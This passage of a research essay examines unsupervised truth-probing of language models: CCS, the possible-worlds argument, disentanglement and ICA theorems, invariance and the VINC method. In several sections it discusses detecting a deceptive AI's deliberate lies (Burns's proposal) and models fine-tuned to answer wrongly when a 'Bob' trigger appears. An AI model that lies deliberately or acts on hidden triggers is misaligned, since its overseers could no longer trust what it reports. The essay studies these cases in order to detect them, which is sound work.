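Each person's beliefs are consistent, but the majority accepts A and accepts B while rejecting "A and B". A probe for "most people believe this" would pass every negation test here but fail a conjunction test. A probe for the share of people who agree would pass both, because that share is an average over three consistent worlds (for "A or B", it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), and only the confidence term would penalize it. No test of this kind can exclude a probe for what Bob, Carol or Dan alone believes.

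### Bishop Stubbs and the coherence theory of truth

Philosophers argued about a closely related problem long before language models existed. According to the coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if it fits with some specified set of propositions. Harold Joachim defended a version of the theory in 1906, and Russell (1907) attacked it.

Russell's example was the proposition that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. Stubbs was not hanged, but someone could invent a crime, a trial and an execution that fit the proposition and each other. A system of false propositions might be just as coherent as the truth, "as in a good novel". The Philosophers' Magazine refers to this as the "Bishop Stubbs objection".

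Joachim had tried to rule out rival systems by appealing to experience. Russell replied that we can also picture the bishop hanging from the gallows without believing it, as we do when we read a novel. To exclude the novel, "experience" has to mean experience of what is true, but truth is what the theory was meant to explain.

Coherence theorists have a better answer, that truth is coherence with a set of propositions people actually believe, and nobody believes the story about the bishop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* considers this answer successful against Russell's version of the objection. Appeals to the largest or simplest system don't work as well, since two systems can be equally large or equally simple.

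Someone who probes a language model can't use this answer, because the probe is supposed to find out which of several coherent systems the model believes. Adding sentences about belief doesn't help, because an arbitrary system can also include propositions about what is believed, as the philosopher Ralph Walker pointed out in 1989. Alice's system would include "I believe that Paris is not in France".

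Label-free methods, however, need coherence only as evidence of truth, not as its definition, and it can be good evidence without being a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* mentions C. I. Lewis's analogy of witnesses whose agreement can justify a verdict that no single witness could.

The analogy also shows what else is needed. If five independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then their unanimous answer is right with probability

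0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%

If each witness is right 50% of the time, a unanimous answer is also right 50% of the time, however many witnesses there are. Agreement can strengthen evidence only if the evidence is already at least slightly better than chance. It also adds little if the witnesses copied from each other. A model's answers to Q3 and Q6 come from the same weights, trained on the same texts, so a misconception that affects one will probably affect the other.

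### Why models may represent many consistent worlds

The possible-worlds argument matters in practice mainly if a model represents consistent worlds other than the true one. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that powerful models will, because they expect such models to simulate the beliefs of other agents. Those beliefs will tend to have the consistency properties of knowledge, so a method that adds new properties may still find a simulated agent's beliefs instead of the model's own.

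Keeping these simulations consistent helps a model predict text. If a character in a story thinks that Paris is in Italy, a model that assigns a high probability to the character looking for an Italian train will predict the rest of the story better than one that doesn't. The more consistently a character thinks, the more consistency conditions the character's beliefs will satisfy.

One suggestion is that a very capable model's own beliefs would be more consistent than its picture of what people believe, since people contradict themselves. A model might also devote less computation to removing contradictions from imaginary worlds than from its picture of the real one. These differences could help distinguish the model's beliefs from those of simulated humans. But the same researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a simulated agent need not be human, and could be nearly identical to the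 model but wrong about the statement in question. Imagining such an agent would help the model work out what follows if it is mistaken.

A method that rewards consistency above all might also select the claims of a short story over the model's own beliefs. Working out exact probabilities for many connected statements is computationally very hard, and the researchers doubt that even a very powerful AI system would have a mostly coherent picture of the world. A story with a dozen facts is much easier to keep free of contradictions.

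There was little direct evidence for simulated beliefs in 2023. Word matching is a simpler explanation for the results of the experiments with Alice's stated opinion. The researchers also built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that had picked up those beliefs. They found many inconsistent probes with low accuracy instead. Most of the researchers still thought it 90–95% likely that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, while one put it at 75%.

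### Burns's intersection of properties and Christiano's reply

Collin Burns was more optimistic. In 2022, he said he aimed to identify the truth uniquely by taking "the intersection of enough properties", of which negation consistency was only the first. He did not expect human oversight to help much with this.

The possible-worlds argument limits which properties can single out truth. A property that holds in all 16 worlds excludes none of them, and neither would a hundred such properties together. At least one property has to distinguish between consistent worlds, so it has to concern something other than logical form, such as how the model computes or stores its answers.

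Some of Burns's proposals were of this kind. Suppose we have found two features in a model, one for what it believes and another for what it thinks a deceptive AI system would say, but don't know which is which. The deceptive system lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns conjectured that it would have to keep track of its lies to tell them deliberately. If so, its internal representations should predict the disagreements better than those behind the honest answers, and we could measure this without labels. We could use the conjecture to tell the two features apart because it doesn't follow from logic alone.

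Paul Christiano, who helped formulate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, agreed with much of Burns's argument but disagreed with its emphasis. In his view, label-free methods mostly work if the model represents truth in a sufficiently simple way, and supervised methods that penalise complicated solutions need almost the same assumption. If truth is a single direction in activation space, reporting it is much simpler than almost any strategy for producing answers that merely look true, and stricter consistency checks could easily exclude the more complicated alternatives.

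Christiano gives consistency a smaller role in his reply, which is compatible with the possible-worlds argument. Consistency checks would remove features that resemble truth only on some questions, and we would have to use simplicity to choose between truth and any fully consistent rival. This works only if the rivals are more complicated than truth. A character's beliefs could also lie along a single direction, and then simplicity might not separate them from the truth.

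Neither Burns nor Christiano was sure that a model would represent truth simply on questions that no human can answer. Burns put the probability at about 75–80%, largely because he thought one could prompt or train a model to do so if it didn't by default. Christiano thought it more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpass humans. He would still have used whatever labels were available, and used consistency mainly to validate the result. He thought that if a method performed well only once the labels were added, one should probably assume it was overfitting.

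## What the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement implies

Researchers working on images met a similar problem before anyone searched language models for truth. They wanted a network to recover the independent factors behind unlabelled pictures, such as an object's shape and colour, which they call disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues describe their own result on truth probes as analogous, but they give the comparison only one sentence. The two results are less alike than the word "analogous" suggests, and their differences help show what a label-free method for finding truth would need.

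### The theorem and a 45-degree rotation

Suppose a program draws squares that vary in two factors, size and brightness, each set by a number picked independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, its representation. The representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the list. If each number in the list changes with both size and brightness, the representation is entangled, even though it may contain all the information in the picture.

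The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. For such factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof builds these functions in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, the share of values that lie below it. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
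2. Replace each percentile with the number at that percentile of a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate them, so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

With two factors, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the normal variables y₁ and y₂ into

u₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (y₂ − y₁)/√2

The joint density of y₁ and y₂ depends only on y₁² + y₂², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves this distance:

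u₁² + u₂² = ½(y₁ + y₂)² + ½(y₂ − y₁)² = y₁² + y₂²

So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals. Any other angle also works, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the coordinates or change their signs. The table shows four squares at each step.

| Size, brightness | y₁, y₂ | u₁, u₂ | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.76, 0.24 |
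| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 0.92, 0.50 |

Between the top two rows only the size changes, yet both new factors change.

A second program could pick the new factors independently and uniformly, convert them back into size and brightness, and draw the square. It would produce the same pictures equally often as the original program. Nobody could tell from the pictures which program drew them, but a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other.

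Locatello and colleagues allow that disentanglement may still work in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Success then depends on the assumptions that the method favours particular solutions and that those solutions are the right ones for the data.

### Twelve thousand trained networks

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much the choice of objective matters. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstruct the picture from them. They compared six objectives meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, on seven datasets of simple images. With 50 random seeds for every combination, they trained more than 12,000 models, which they scored with six measures of disentanglement that all use the true factors.

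On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A good seed with a poor setting often beat a bad seed with a good setting. The exact shares depend on the six strengths the researchers chose in advance, and the results come from small image models from 2018.

Optimisation succeeded in making the numbers that the networks sampled for each picture largely uncorrelated, but the solutions still differed widely in how well they separated the factors. CCS probes depend on their random starting points in a similar way.

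Someone without labels would also need a way to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that require no labels, such as reconstruction error, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They then took the settings that scored best on one dataset and used them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% when they also changed the measure of disentanglement. With the same dataset and measure but a new seed, it did so 80.7% of the time. Good settings therefore carried over mainly to data for which the researchers already had labels.

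### Linear and nonlinear independent component analysis

The theorem builds on older work on independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. A typical example is two microphones that each record two voices at different volumes. If the mixing is linear, the recordings are x = As, where s contains the sources and A is an unknown matrix. PCA can remove the correlations between the recordings, which leaves only a rotation to find.

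*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the Gaussian case as an old problem in statistics. If the sources are Gaussian, every rotation of them is also Gaussian and independent, so we cannot tell from the data which rotation is right. Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Take two independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and rotate them by 45 degrees to get u₁ and u₂. When the tosses agree, u₁ is √2 or −√2 and u₂ is 0. When they differ, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is √2 or −√2. u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever u₁ is 0, u₂ is not. A search for independent components would therefore reject this rotation.

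In 1994, Pierre Comon proved a general theorem that linear ICA recovers the sources up to their order, scale and sign if at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the proof to the fact that two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

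Nonlinear mixing is much harder to undo. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. For example, if x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, g can be the percentile of a person's weight among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so height and g count as independent components. But so do weight and the percentile of a person's height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable could then be taken for a source. According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), the construction produces independent components even when the original sources were not independent.

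Non-Gaussian sources don't help here, because the percentile steps in Locatello and colleagues' proof turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian one. Requiring the mixing to be linear rules those steps out. Their theorem adds to the 1999 result an explicit alternative in which every factor is mixed with every other.

### Where the analogy with truth holds

Both impossibility results rely on a symmetry that can turn the right solution into a wrong one with the same score. The symmetries are rotations in disentanglement and per-question flips in CCS.

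But the disentanglement theorem applies to many more methods. The rotation leaves the distribution of the pictures unchanged, so no method that uses only the pictures can succeed, whatever its objective, whereas a per-question flip leaves only the CCS loss unchanged. In truth probing, the language model is already trained, so its activations are fixed, and they may represent the truth and Alice's opinions differently. If the truth accounted for more of their variance, PCA would favour it even though the CCS loss does not. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems do not rule out such a method, but they give no reason to think it would find truth.

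An impossibility theorem for truth as strong as the one for pictures would need two models that have different beliefs but give a method the same input. We can at least imagine such a pair, in which both models store the same two labellings along the same two directions at some layer. In one model, later layers use labelling A to answer factual questions and labelling B to predict what a character would say. In the other, the roles are reversed. Any method that receives only the activations from that layer must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one. To tell the models apart, it would also have to examine the later layers.

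The wrong solutions also differ in how low their loss can go. Let t be the correct answer to a question and a be Alice's, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that a linear probe can read both from the activations. Its score for a question is then αt + βa, where the weights determine α and β. An equal mixture (α = β) with large weights outputs values close to 1 and 0 on the pairs where Alice is right, but 0.5 and 0.5 where she is wrong, which gives a loss of 0.25 on each of those pairs. On the four questions from earlier, where Alice is wrong twice, its average loss is 0.125, while the true labelling and Alice's can both get arbitrarily close to zero.

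For unequal mixtures, the feature with the larger coefficient determines every answer. A probe with α = 2 and β = 1 has scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, whose signs always match the correct answer. Apart from exact ties, the mixtures therefore yield only four labellings: the truth, Alice's opinions and the reversal of each. In disentanglement, by contrast, every angle gives a different solution. The confidence term of CCS, which plays no part in the argument for negation consistency, has the same role as non-Gaussian sources in linear ICA. It excludes the even mixture but does not help to choose between the truth and Alice's opinions.

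### Separating features without naming them

Yes-or-no features are not Gaussian, so if t and a were independent and mixed linearly, ICA could recover both, but only up to order and sign. This ambiguity hardly matters for pictures of squares, because one can vary each recovered number and see whether the square grows or brightens. It is most of the problem for questions that nobody can check, because ICA does not show which component is the truth and which is Alice's opinions, or which sign of the truth component means true.

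With N recovered components, 2N labellings remain. For 20 components that is 40 labellings, or about 5.3 bits, well below the 10 bits that Burns thought would probably make little difference. Full identifiability in the ICA sense would therefore reduce the problem to a short list without solving it. ICA also needs the features to be independent, and many of the most important rivals to truth are not independent of it. For example, the truth and what most people believe agree on most questions.

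An experiment by Vicidomini shows how a label-free calculation can find a clear feature that is not truth. The experiment used true and false versions of each fact, with and without "not". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini computed the top axis of the differences between true and false sentences, including both those with "not" and those without it. This axis had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction, but only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

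Vicidomini constructed the polarity direction by taking the vector from false to true sentences without "not" and subtracting the corresponding vector for sentences with "not". It therefore points towards true among ordinary sentences and towards false among negated ones. Like the third direction that Schouten and Bloem found in Llama-2-7b, it represents the XOR of truth and negation. The general truth direction, which is the sum of the same two vectors, ranked true negated sentences above false ones with an AUC of 0.954. Constructing the general truth direction required labels, but the top axis could be found without them.

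### Auxiliary variables

Since 1999, researchers have found several kinds of extra information that make nonlinear ICA identifiable. One is an auxiliary variable observed alongside the data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives time segments, class labels and experimental conditions as examples. If the auxiliary variable changes the sources' distributions in sufficiently diverse ways, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

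The 45-degree rotation shows why this helps. The mean of u₁u₂ is half the difference between the variances of y₂ and y₁, so it is zero when both variances are 1. Suppose the variance of y₁ rises to 4 in a second time segment. The mean of u₁u₂ becomes ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so the mixed variables are correlated in that segment. This distinguishes them from y₁ and y₂, which are still independent.

For truth, the auxiliary variable could be the source of a text. Statements from an encyclopaedia are more often true than statements from a satirical website, whereas Alice might agree with both equally often, so comparing the two sources could help separate truth from Alice's opinions. But identifying which feature is truth also requires knowing that the encyclopaedia is more reliable. This requires far less human knowledge about what is true than labelling every statement, but it still requires some.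 The comparison would also fail to separate truth from common belief if the encyclopaedia contained both more true statements and more commonly believed ones than the satirical website. Data from several environments, such as different prompts or speakers, can be used in the same way.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that sources can also be identifiable without an auxiliary variable, under suitable assumptions about how they are mixed. For truth, the corresponding assumption would be about how a model stores it, for instance along a single direction. Such an assumption may be correct, but it does not follow from consistency.

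### Pairs in which few things change

Pairs of observations can also help, if some factors stay the same within each pair. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models, using pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. A network encodes the difference between the two texts' activation vectors as a list of numbers with as many zeros as possible, then reconstructs the difference from that list.

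Joshi and colleagues can identify the concepts only up to a linear mixture without the preference for zeros, but adding it lets them prove identifiability up to order and scale. The preference helps because mixing creates extra nonzero numbers. For example, if only the size of a square changes, the description might be (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, −0.71).

The theorem requires that, for any two concepts, some pair changes the first without changing the second. The contrast pairs of CCS violate this condition because replacing "Yes" with "No" always changes the answer word, whether the text is true, and whether it agrees with Alice. Since truth and agreement with Alice always change together, the preference for few changes cannot separate them.

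An experimenter could add pairs that separate truth from agreement with a stated opinion. If the prompt states Alice's opinion, reversing that statement changes whether the text agrees with her but not whether it is true. Pairing two different questions with the same answer word and the same stated opinion leaves her agreement unchanged but changes the truth of the text in some cases. The experimenter could write all of these pairs without knowing any answers. The theorem would still not apply exactly, because it assumes changes that vary continuously in size, and it would not reveal which of the separated concepts is truth.

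Joshi and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, among other datasets, with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. The learned numbers had a correlation score of 0.76 with the concept labels, close to the 0.78 of a linear probe trained with labels. Ordinary sparse autoencoders, which describe single activation vectors instead of differences, scored between 0.71 and 0.74. On an artificial dataset with two correlated concepts, only one of which changed in each pair, the new method scored 0.90 and the ordinary ones 0.50 to 0.58. This much larger gap is encouraging for separating truth from features that usually accompany it.

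However, the score uses labels to match each concept with one of the learned numbers. It therefore measures whether some number in the list tracks truthfulness, and a user without labels would still have to work out which number that is.

### Steering vectors

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a model's behaviour is not enough to identify a steering vector, which is a vector added to the model's activations to change its output. For example, to make answers more truthful, one might add the average difference between the activations on prompts that encourage truthful answers and those on prompts that encourage false ones.

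For small changes, adding v shifts the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If some vector m has no effect, so that Jm = 0, then

J(v + m) = Jv + Jm = Jv

and v and v + m change the output equally. There are infinitely many such vectors if there is one, because any multiple of m works too. The argument has a gap, though. J differs from prompt to prompt, and showing that each prompt has a vector without effect does not show that one vector has no effect on all prompts.

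Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and had a classifier rate the resulting texts. For truthfulness, the average difference in ratings was about 0.09 standard deviations on both models, which is negligible by the usual convention. In another test with several sets of prompts, the difference rose to about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vector. They attribute this larger difference to noise in the classifier.

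Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector still changed the output scores. On Qwen, they shifted the next-token scores by 118 on average, slightly more than the 113 from the truthfulness vector. On Llama, the shift was 121 for random vectors and 206 for the truthfulness vector. Jm is therefore not zero for a random perpendicular vector, and the ratings may be similar partly because the classifier misses differences between the texts.

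Although truthfulness was one of the traits, the result is about directions, not about which statements are true. A probe's direction can also vary, but harmlessly, since adding a vector orthogonal to all the activations to the probe's weights changes its direction but none of its answers. The steering result matters more for a common kind of evidence, where researchers add a supposed truth direction to the activations and find that the answers become more truthful. If many directions have this effect, the experiment does not show which of them the model uses to represent truth.

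### What next-token prediction determines

Some theorems start from the training objective of the language model rather than that of a probe. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate text, and prove that the final activations f(x) of a well-trained model are then approximately

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

Here log p(c | x) lists the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts given the text x, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The result holds under several conditions, including that a text nearly determines its concepts. It could explain why linear probes work, and Liu and colleagues report supporting experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families.

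Truth appears in this work only as an example of a concept. If it is among the concepts that generate text, the theorem gives some reason to expect that a linear probe can detect it. The same reasoning applies to any speaker's opinions, which also influence the text that follows. Because the matrix A is unknown, the theorem does not identify which direction belongs to which concept.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares different models that agree on the probability of every next token. It proves that, apart from components that don't affect these probabilities, the models' final activations are equal up to a linear transformation. Under further conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all the models or in none. One example is whether a linear probe on the activations for a text can predict the model's reply to "Is the text written in English?"

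The question could also be "Is this statement true?", but the theorem would then be about the model's reply, which may repeat a common misconception. Label-free probing is most useful when a model represents the right answer without giving it. If that information doesn't affect the next-token probabilities, it lies in components the theorem doesn't cover, and two models with identical outputs may store it in entirely different ways.

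## Invariance across prompts, speakers and languages

Whether cats are mammals doesn't depend on how we word the question, who asks it or what language they speak. A truth feature should therefore give the same answer to every version of a question. This requirement, called invariance, can exclude some features that pass every test of logical consistency. For example, a feature that tracks the beliefs of whoever is speaking in a text may be consistent, but its answers change when the speaker changes.

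To state the assumption exactly, suppose that an experimenter writes each of n questions in m versions, and let y(q, v) be the label of question q in version v. Invariance requires

y(q, 1) = y(q, 2) = … = y(q, m)  for every question q

Requiring invariance is reasonable only if all the versions mean the same thing. "I am a doctor" is true for some speakers and false for others, and translating "Is it legal to drive at 16?" may change which country the reader has in mind. The experimenter has to know that two texts mean the same thing, but not whether they are true.

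The assumption becomes an extra term in the loss:

CCS loss + λ × average of [p̃(q, v) − p̄(q)]²

Here p̃(q, v) is the probe's averaged prediction for question q in version v, p̄(q) is the mean of these predictions over all versions, and the positive number λ weights the new term. If a probe answers yes in one of two versions and no in the other, its predictions are 1 and 0, their mean is 0.5, and the new term is 0.25. If it gives the same prediction both times, the term is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

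### What the assumption excludes

With n yes-or-no questions in m versions each, there are 2ⁿᵐ possible labellings without the invariance term, because each version can have its own label. The term allows only one answer per question, which leaves 2ⁿ. For four questions in three versions each, the number of labellings falls from 4,096 to 16. For 1,000 questions in ten versions each, the number of undetermined binary choices falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

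But four questions have 16 possible labellings, and adding extra versions of the questions doesn't rule any of them out. By Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, each labelling has a probe with a CCS loss of zero. If that probe gives the same outputs for every version of a question, the new term is also zero.

Invariance does exclude features that vary between versions of the same input. Suppose each film review has two versions, and the experimenter randomly and independently picks "Banana" or "Shed" to include in each. A probe that tracks the word will give conflicting answers on about half the reviews.

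Extra versions also make it harder for a linear probe to fit labels that the model doesn't represent. In 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe can give 1,000 questions almost any labels. With ten versions of each question, the same probe has to fit 10,000 differences between paired texts, and by Cover's formula it can produce only about 2⁴⁶⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. If the differences pointed in random directions, the chance that it could produce even one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings that give every version of a question the same label would be less than 1 in 2⁴³²⁰. Real paraphrases have similar activations, so the actual effect is much weaker, and versions with identical activations would exclude nothing. Varied wording still helps rule out arbitrary labellings, but not a feature that the model computes from the content of the question and stores in the same way each time.

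The table sorts some rivals of truth by whether their answer changes between versions.

| Feature | Changes between versions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's opinion, stated in the prompt and reversed in half the versions | yes | excluded |
| Alice's opinion, stated the same way in every version | no | remains |
| What the speaker believes, with speakers who disagree | yes | excluded |
| Scientific consensus | no | remains |
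| What most people in the world believe | no | remains |
| What most speakers of the text's language believe | yes, if beliefs differ between languages | excluded |
| Sentiment of the wording | yes, if the paraphrases differ in tone | excluded |
| Whether the event described is pleasant | no | remains |

Alice's opinion appears twice because the outcome depends on how the experimenter writes the versions. If her opinion stays attached to its question, it stays the same across any number of paraphrases. The experimenter can exclude it only by suspecting that it might be a distractor and deliberately varying it. Nobody can vary scientific consensus this way, because it is the same however we phrase the question.

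Harmfulness is another property of the content. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS probes on 16 models with matched pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a sexist claim about women's ability to lead and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They treat a high probe output as the model's belief in a statement, and check whether a model that agrees with the safe statement also rejects the harmful one. A probe that detected prejudice instead of falsehood could also pass this check, however the statements were worded. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which lowered the scores of the models that had separated the statements well. This suggests that those probes respond to the meaning of "not", which we would expect whether they track truth or harm.

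### VINC and paraphrases

In spring 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked on VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance), a method with built-in paraphrase invariance. A version called VINC-S can also use labels.

VINC extends PCA on the differences between paired texts. For a direction w, PCA maximises the variance of w·x⁺ − w·x⁻, where x⁺ and x⁻ are now the activation vectors of the two texts. This variance expands to

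Var(w·x⁺) + Var(w·x⁻) − 2 Cov(w·x⁺, w·x⁻)

The first two terms reward directions along which the activations vary a lot. The third rewards directions along which the two texts of a pair have opposite scores, so it is the part of PCA that works like negation consistency.

EleutherAI gives each part a separate weight and adds invariance. The method starts with a cluster of paraphrases for each statement and another for its negation. It computes the average activation vector of each cluster, and uses these averages for the variance and covariance terms. The invariance term is minus the variance of the scores within a cluster, averaged over clusters. With w restricted to length one, the objective is to maximise

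wᵀ(αA_var + βA_inv + γA_neg + δA_sup)w

where the matrices A describe the activations and the weights α, β, γ and δ control variance, invariance, negation consistency and supervision. The supervision term rewards a large distance between the means of the true and false examples. The best w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the calculation needs no random starting point. EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose its sign.

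An invented example shows what the invariance term does. Suppose each feature has its own direction and gives a score of 1 or −1. The two texts of a pair have opposite scores, and each of the four original questions has two versions. We set δ to zero and keep Alice's opinions the same as before.

| Feature | Scores of the "Yes" text for Q3 | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 1 | 2α + 2γ |
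| Alice's opinion, the same in both versions | −1, −1 | 2α + 2γ |
| Alice's opinion, reversed in the second version | −1, 1 | −2β |

The reversed opinion does worse than truth even if β is zero, because its scores cancel when the method averages over the cluster. The fixed opinion does as well as truth for any choice of weights.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of 12 tasks with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the context contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice". They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice in the context and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for using only the difference between the means of true and false examples and 0.611 for PCA on the pairs. The negation term lowered this average, and the best settings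 left it out. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small, says that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and considers the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

The benchmark is an especially hard test for paraphrase invariance. Every training context contained Alice, so "correct" and "what the person named in the context would say" always had the same labels. Rewording the questions could not separate the two, but adding contexts with Bob could have, without more labels. EleutherAI also notes that the probes read the activations at the answer token, and that fine-tuning had not prepared the models for this position. They think invariance may be worth trying again with more capable models, although Collin Burns and others found it unhelpful in a different setting in 2023.

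In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues compared using a single prompt template with using several on three datasets and saw no major effect. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, a single template was slightly worse for two of the three models. On film reviews with Chinchilla, a single template was slightly better, and its results varied less between random starts. These results provide little evidence about the effect of an invariance term, because the CCS loss never compares two versions of the same question, so a probe isn't penalized for answering yes in one template and no in another.

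### What three independent views reveal

Invariance rewards agreement between versions, but agreement alone doesn't show how accurate the answers are. If errors are independent across versions, though, we can work out each version's accuracy without labels.

Let t be the correct answer to a question, 1 for yes and −1 for no, with both equally common. Three views (for example, probes on three different kinds of text) give answers v₁, v₂ and v₃, also 1 or −1. View i is right with probability aᵢ, whichever answer is correct. Define

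cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1

which is the correlation between view i and the truth. It is 1 for a view that is always right, 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong. If the errors are independent, then the correlation between two views is the product of their correlations with the truth:

E[v₁v₂] = c₁c₂,  E[v₁v₃] = c₁c₃,  E[v₂v₃] = c₂c₃

We can measure the left-hand sides by counting how often the views agree, since the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

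| Views | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

Someone who knows only the correlations can multiply the two that involve view 1 and divide by the third:

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8 or −0.8. If c₁ is 0.8, then c₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which gives the original accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If c₁ is −0.8, the other two are also negative, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, because a view that matches t 90% of the time matches −t 10% of the time, and likewise for the other two. The ambiguity is again a single global flip, so knowing that any one view is better than chance resolves it for all three.

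Two views would not be enough to estimate each view's accuracy, because a correlation of 0.48 could come from 0.8 × 0.6, 0.96 × 0.5 or many other products. This estimate is the main benefit of using three views. A majority vote among them is right 90.2% of the time, which is barely better than view 1 alone.

### Why prompts to one model are not independent

A misconception will probably affect most wordings of a question, because the same network answers all of them. Errors also concentrate on harder questions.

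Languages seem a better source of independent views, since a model is trained on partly different texts in each. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. In the other languages, the models correctly judged an average of 72.7% of all claims, but 84.3% of the claims they had judged correctly in English. If errors in different languages were independent, the two figures would be the same.

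Shared errors distort the estimates. Suppose views 1 and 2 from the example make some of the same mistakes, which raises their correlation from 0.48 to 0.6, while the other two correlations stay the same. The formula then gives c₁² = (0.6 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.8, and the estimated accuracies are about 95%, 84% and 68%. These estimates are too high for the two views that share errors and slightly too low for the independent one.

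A fourth view would help to detect this. With four views there are six correlations but only four unknowns, and independence requires that

E[v₁v₂] × E[v₃v₄] = E[v₁v₃] × E[v₂v₄]

because both sides equal c₁c₂c₃c₄. An extra correlation between views 1 and 2 alone would break the equation.

No such check can detect a worse case, in which all the views track what most people believe. Suppose that common belief is correct on 80% of the questions, and that the views match it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with independent deviations. The correlations are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the calculation still returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these numbers now measure how often each view matches common belief. If the deviations are also unrelated to where common belief is wrong, the views are correct on only 74%, 68% and 62% of the questions. Adding more views would confirm the wrong result,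 because the method recovers whatever hidden bit the views have in common.

### Negation and the depth of the network

So far we have assumed that the model represents truth the same way in every version. If it doesn't, a linear probe with an invariance term may have no truth direction to find. Most of the evidence on this comes from probes trained with labels.

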